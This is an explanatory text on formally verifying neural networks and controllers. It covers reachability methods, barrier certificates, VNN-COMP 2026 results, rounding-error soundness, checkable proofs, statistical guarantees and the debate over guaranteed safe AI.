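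In the main example, one recurrent network with four memory units models two carts connected by springs, and a second with eight memory units controls the carts. At the fifth step, nine ReLUs were undecided, so nine binary variables gave the exact reachable set, while two gave an over-approximation. The backward analysis found the initial states that reach a chosen unsafe region at that step. Both networks are very small. The first only approximates the carts' physics, so a proof about this loop applies to the learned model, and the real carts may behave differently.

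### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

The methods above take the controller as given. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability asks whether any controller could keep the system safe from a given state. Let c(x) be a safety margin that is negative exactly in the bad states. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, give the calculation in discrete time. It starts with V = c at the final step and works backward:

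Vₖ(x) = min( c(x), maxᵤ min_d Vₖ₊₁(f(x, u, d)) )

Here f gives the next state, u is the command and d is the disturbance. The controller chooses u to maximize the future margin, and the disturbance minimizes it. As the number of steps grows, the result approaches a value function V. If V(x) ≥ 0, some choice of commands keeps a system that starts at x safe. If V(x) < 0, disturbances can force a violation.

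Suppose a vehicle is 5 metres from a wall and moves 3 metres per step. Each step, braking can reduce its speed by at most 1 metre per step. Even with full braking, it travels another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres. Its current margin is c = 5, but V = 5 − 6 = −1, so a crash is already unavoidable.

A value function can also protect a system while it runs. A safety filter lets the usual controller act as long as V would stay at 0 or above after the next step, and otherwise replaces its command with the safest one. Rober and colleagues extend this filter to systems that do not know their exact state. In their example, a simulated aircraft taxis along a runway and a neural network estimates its position from camera images. When an attacker slightly changes the images, the aircraft leaves the runway if it has no filter.

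Their filter uses CROWN to enclose all positions consistent with the altered image, then chooses the rudder angle that is best for the worst of these positions. The aircraft stayed on the runway, and the calculation took about 0.03 seconds of each 0.1-second step. The guarantee assumes a known limit on the attack and on the network's ordinary error. The enclosure must also be small enough that the same steering direction helps at every dangerous position in it. If the aircraft could be close to either edge of the runway, no single rudder angle would be safe in both cases.

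The standard way to compute V uses a grid of states, which severely limits how many state variables the method can handle. With 100 grid points per variable, the three variables of the taxiing aircraft need a million points, six variables need a trillion, and the 12 variables of the drone in ARCH-COMP need 10²⁴. Rober and colleagues plan to try learned approximations of V, which can handle more variables.

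### Barrier certificates

A proof that a drone is safe for five seconds does not rule out a crash in the sixth. A barrier certificate covers unlimited time without computing a reachable set. It is a function h that is at least 0 in every initial state and negative in every bad state. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, state the main condition for a controller π:

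∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0

The left side is the rate at which h changes as the plant moves, and α is a positive constant. Inside the safe region h may fall, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches 0, and it cannot fall at all at the boundary, where h = 0. A run that starts with h ≥ 0 therefore keeps h ≥ 0 forever, so the set where h ≥ 0 plays the same role as an inductive invariant for a program.

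For example, suppose ẋ = u, and a network gives u = −0.5x with an error of at most 0.1. We want to show that x never leaves the range from −1 to 1, so we choose h = 1 − x². Its rate of change is −2xu, which is at least x² − 0.2|x|. With α = 1, the condition becomes

x² − 0.2|x| ≥ −(1 − x²)

This simplifies to 0.2|x| ≤ 1, which is true throughout the range. The proof needs only this one check, so no error can accumulate from step to step.

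For larger systems, α,β-CROWN can check the condition over a box that contains the safe region. It must show that at every point in the box, either the inequality holds or h is negative. It splits the box where its linear bounds are too loose, and can process thousands of pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. If h is a neural network, it also computes bounds on the gradient of h.

The hard part is finding h. A check can fail on a safe system just because h was a poor choice. One approach is to train the controller and the certificate together, adding each counterexample the verifier finds to the training data. Another is to train directly on the verifier's bounds. Li and colleagues report that for a two-dimensional drone model, verification was five times faster after training on the bounds than after training on counterexamples.

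## How far to trust a verdict about a neural network

A neural network verifier can have bugs, and its arithmetic may differ from that of the network it checks. The largest public test of these tools is VNN-COMP, an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports how 13 tools performed on 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

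### Results of VNN-COMP 2026

A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer costs 150, and "unknown" scores 0. Answering therefore pays off only if the answer is right with a probability above 15/16, or about 94%, which is almost the same threshold as in the software competition SV-COMP. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems in total, so the maximum score was 2,400:

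| Place | Tool | Score | Solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 3,164 (94%) | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,279 | 3,108 (92%) | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,814 | 2,679 (79%) | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 2,637 (78%) | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,150 | 1,991 (59%) | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,056 | 1,776 (53%) | 1 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665 | 1,551 (46%) | 14 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 (8%) | 955 |

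α,β-CROWN also solved all 245 problems in the extended track. It had won the previous year too, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Its team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, so some of the problems may suit its methods.

The last column also counts missing and invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples. NeuralSAT lost third place because of penalties. It solved 89% of the 1,080 problems in the safeNLP benchmark, but its 86 wrong answers reduced its score there to 0. Without penalties on safeNLP and one other benchmark, it would have had about 1,866 points.

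SuperSimple, a minimal tool that never splits a problem into cases, solved almost half of the problems. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. On a malware-detection benchmark it solved 149 of 150 problems, one more than vibecheck, so this benchmark no longer distinguishes advanced tools from simple ones.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Unlike SV-COMP's organisers, VNN-COMP's usually do not know the expected answer to each problem, so they count "safe" as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool can therefore earn points without a proof. SobolBox, for example, searches for a network's highest and lowest outputs and answers "safe" if none of those it finds violates the property. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". These answers earned points on 204 problems, and only two of SobolBox's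 answers in the regular track counted as wrong.

On a benchmark of 200 problems about vision transformers, which are image classifiers with attention layers, a tool called ACT returned "safe" for all 200. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123 safe. ACT may have a very good method for these networks, but a program that always returned "safe" could have got the same score, because the benchmark's designers had removed most problems with a known counterexample. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

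Two benchmarks avoid this difficulty by using problems constructed to have known answers. SAT ReLU turns 100 Boolean formulas into networks, using a method much like the one in the proof that verification is NP-complete, and exactly half of the formulas can be satisfied. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100.

An unsound verifier can look reliable if it finds the easy counterexamples with a gradient attack and wrongly reports the remaining properties as proved, because other verifiers may miss the harder counterexamples too. SoundnessBench tests for this by including counterexamples that gradient attacks are unlikely to find. Its two networks use only standard operations so that most tools can take part. On its 60 problems, SuperSimple's attack found no counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45, vibecheck 39 and NeuralSAT 13. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers, and α,β-CROWN,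 whose team produced the benchmark, gave one, its only wrong answer in the competition.

In 2026, a false proof still counted as wrong only if a tool found the hidden counterexample. The organisers plan to explore scoring results against the known answers instead.

### A verifier written with AI

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines methods from the earlier sections, including zonotopes, star sets, optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,340 problems (92%) across both tracks and gave no wrong answers.

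The competition is good evidence that vibecheck has no common bug. Vibecheck gave 1,947 "safe" answers in the regular track, and no other tool refuted any of them with a valid counterexample. The evidence is weaker for rare bugs, since an error could go unnoticed if no competitor solved the same problem. The same is true of verifiers written by people. The result is also weaker evidence about whether an AI could build a reliable verifier for a new kind of system, because most of vibecheck's methods and many of the benchmarks were already public.

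### Rounding errors

Most proofs about networks treat weights and outputs as real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep only about seven digits in the common 32-bit format. The computer therefore rounds the result of almost every operation, and the verifier's own calculations usually contain rounding errors too. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* reports preliminary experiments in which several leading verifiers were unsound, and proposes JET, a solver that accounts for rounding and runs on graphics processors.

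In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point errors. They adjusted the brightness of an image until a complete verifier's answer was about to change from "robust" to "not robust". Near this point, they found altered images that the network misclassified, even though the verifier had ruled such images out. They also designed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

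Verifiers usually guard against rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the true one. PyRAT's developers promise this soundness on ordinary processors, but not on the graphics processors that the tool also uses. Even with careful rounding, the range contains the output that the network would produce in exact arithmetic, which may differ from the deployed network's output.

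Suppose one neuron computes

d = 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216

With real numbers, d = 1. But the 32-bit format cannot represent 16,777,217, so a machine that adds from left to right rounds the first sum to 16,777,216 and gets d = 0, while a machine that cancels the two large numbers first gets d = 1. Suppose the network adds 1,000 × (1 − d) to the score of one class. If a verifier cancels the large numbers first, it finds that this term is always 0 and can prove that the network is robust. On a machine that adds from left to right, the term is 1,000 and the network chooses that class for almost every input.

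If the verifier added the numbers from left to right, careful rounding would reveal the problem by giving a range of 0 to 2 for d. Graphics processors and software libraries often change the order of operations to save time, so to be safe, a verifier would have to cover every order the deployed system might use.

Another option is to verify the network's code instead of its mathematical description. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) consider using ordinary software verifiers, which can already reason about floating-point arithmetic and other implementation details. But this turns every multiplication into an operation on individual bits, which makes the formulas much larger than the linear bounds in the earlier sections.

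### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Rounding also affects counterexamples. If an output lies very close to the limit, the same input can violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP therefore accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints slightly, but under that rule two contradictory answers could both count as correct.

For instance, the two-neuron network from the earlier sections has a maximum output of exactly 2, so its output can never reach 2.00005. A verifier can prove this. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input (1, 0), which gives 2, also counts as a counterexample.

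The VNN-COMP 2026 report describes stricter rules. A counterexample's input must lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers compute the output themselves with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and any tool that answered "safe" loses points. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but no other tool loses any.

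Contradictory answers can therefore both earn points, and this seems to have happened. On a benchmark of 50 cruise-control problems, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, while vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one problem had both a "proof" and a "counterexample", yet none of the three tools lost points. A user who needs a clear answer in such a case could require a safety margin, for example by proving that the output stays below 1.99 when the real limit is 2.

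### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but a verdict of "safe" usually comes without evidence. Some verifiers, such as Reluplex's successor Marabou, can now produce a proof that a simpler program can check, much like the witnesses in SV-COMP.

The proof follows the verifier's splits. For the claim that the two-neuron network's output y never exceeds 2.5, the verifier needed three cases. In the case where both neurons are on, a violation would have to satisfy

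y = 2x₁, x₁ ≤ 1, y > 2.5

Multiplying the second condition by 2 and combining it with the first gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts the third. The proof only has to record the multipliers. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. The checker multiplies, adds and confirms the contradiction, and can use exact fractions to avoid rounding. It also confirms that the cases cover both the "on" and the "off" side of every split.

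Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a programming language with a theorem prover, so that they could prove the checker correct. A user then no longer has to trust Marabou's much larger code.

The size of a proof depends on the number of cases, because each needs its own multipliers. If a verifier splits a problem into five million cases and each needs 1,000 eight-byte multipliers, the proof is 40 GB. The fastest tools also use approximate calculations on graphics processors, and they would have to turn the results into exact proofs. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs for "safe" answers, but its organisers call this a long-term goal.

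A different approach is to write the verifier inside a proof system. TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean* presents a library that uses the same definition of a network for training, checking and proofs. Users can choose the numerical precision and prove bounds on rounding error. According to TorchLean's *Verification*, each result must rest either on a theorem about what the network computes or on an explicitly named outside assumption. Developers can also verify an existing tool one component at a time. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine in the VeRAPAk Neural Network Verifier* (2026) does this for the component that divides the inputs into pieces. Partitioning is a sensible place to start, because if the pieces leave a gap, the tool never checks the inputs inside it.

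### What a correct verdict covers

A correct proof covers one network, one region of inputs and one property. The regions are often tiny. In a VNN-COMP benchmark about indoor robots, the camera may move or turn by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Four tools proved that the network's classification stays the same in 93 of 100 such cases. These proofs do not cover a camera that moves by a centimetre, or a room that is not in the dataset.

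Many important requirements are also hard to write as conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. For example, a car should brake if there is a pedestrian ahead, but nobody can list the pixel values that show a pedestrian. Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026) point out that current tools accept only low-level constraints on raw inputs and outputs, and that networks have no explicit link between their internal values and concepts that people understand.

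The safeNLP benchmark shows how much can be lost when a question about sentences is turned into one about numbers. It tests two networks meant for chatbots, one of which recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark then uses the smallest box containing the points for many rephrasings of a sentence, and requires the network to classify every point in the box correctly. The network has only 128 hidden neurons, and the best tools settled all 1,080 problems, finding violations in 662.

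Some of these violations may not matter, because a box also contains points that do not correspond to any sentence. Even with a proof, a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

### The size of networks that tools can verify

The number of parameters, or trained weights, is a poor guide to difficulty. These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 benchmarks:

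| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |

The 138-million-parameter network is the largest, but there are only 18 problems for it, and some allow only a few pixels to change. If few inputs change, or they change very little, most neurons stay either on or off and the bounds remain tight. The vision transformers are harder to verify, partly because of their attention layers, even though they are about 2,000 times smaller and were designed with fewer layers and attention heads to make verification easier. The CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks also leave out problems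 that simple bounds can settle, which lowers the share solved.

Today's large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, at least a million times as many as these transformers. Memory alone would be a serious obstacle. To express the bounds of 100,000 neurons in terms of 100,000 earlier ones, a tool may need ten billion coefficients, which take up 40 GB at four bytes each, while the graphics processors in the competition had 24 GB. A tool can process the neurons in smaller groups, but this takes longer, and the bounds still get looser with every layer. Even with unlimited computing power, the user would still need to define a region of texts and a forbidden set of replies.

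### Guarantees that allow exceptions

For larger networks, some tools offer a weaker guarantee based on conformal prediction, a statistical method. Kaulen and colleagues include NNV's description of its version, which scales better to large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

1. Choose a probability distribution over the inputs and draw m of them at random.
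2. Run the network on each and sort the outputs from lowest to highest.
3. Use the k-th lowest output as the upper bound.

If the next input comes from the same distribution, its output is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the order, so it stays within the bound with probability at least k/(m + 1).

For the two-neuron network, suppose we draw 999 inputs at random and take the highest output, 1.996, as the bound. The next random input then has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output within the bound. This probability accounts for the randomness of both the 999 draws and the new input. The chance that more than 1% of all inputs produce outputs above the bound is below 1 in 20,000, because 999 random inputs would almost certainly have included one of them.

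The method doesn't use the network's internals, so it takes only the computation needed to run the network m times. But the true maximum is 2, so the bound of 1.996 is wrong for some inputs, and an attacker who searches for them will find them. The guarantee also fails if the inputs in use follow a different distribution from the sample. Even a failure rate of 0.1% means about a thousand failures a day in a system that handles a million requests a day. VNN-COMP's result tables do not distinguish between answers of this kind and proofs.

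### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part framework for guaranteeing the safety of much more general AI systems. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. Instead of ruling out harm completely, the proof can show that its probability is below some limit.

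The filter that kept a simulated aircraft on its runway in the previous section is a small example. Its world model is the aircraft's equations of motion, its specification is that the aircraft stays on the runway, and it uses CROWN's bounds to choose a safe rudder angle. Even this guarantee assumes a limit on how much an attacker can change the camera image.

Critics object that no one can fully specify or model harm in the real world. To prove that a DNA synthesizer never makes anything dangerous, we would need a definition of "dangerous" and a model of what every possible sequence does in a living body. If the model left out one biological mechanism, the proof would remain valid but people could still get hurt. Peterson's algorithm had the same problem on a small scale, when a proof did not hold on real processors because its model left out store buffers. Engineers could repair that model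 because they knew how the hardware worked, but nobody understands human biology or society that well.

Supporters can reply that where an outcome is uncertain, a world model can allow several possibilities, just as the railway model allowed the trains to arrive at any time. This makes the proof more reliable but harder to obtain, because if the model allows almost anything to happen, even useful actions can't be proved safe. Supporters can also choose a narrower requirement, such as limiting the DNA machine to an approved list of sequences, which can be verified without a model of the body. The proof would then show only that the machine keeps to the list, and people would still have to decide which sequences belong on it.

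Another reply is to avoid deploying neural networks directly. Max Tegmark, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, argues in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that people should stop assuming they will automatically deploy powerful networks. AI could instead write ordinary programs with proofs that they are correct. Tegmark's group is already working on a formally verified version of the messaging app Signal. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tests how well language models write programs with such proofs, and lets them revise a program to make the proof easier. Tegmark reports success rates of 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verified programs, and expects these rates to rise quickly.

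Progress since then supports that expectation. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 widely tested libraries. The proofs cover the compiled code, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate them. They average about 1.5 million lines per library, far more than anyone could read, so users have to rely on the proof checker and the statements of the properties.

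This weakens the argument that proofs take too much work, but it does not answer the objection about harm. A security property describes what a program does with its own data and can be stated exactly. For tasks such as recognising pedestrians or holding a conversation, nobody has an exact specification or an ordinary program that performs as well as a neural network. Verified code could still restrict what such a network does, but choosing the right restrictions again requires a model of the world.
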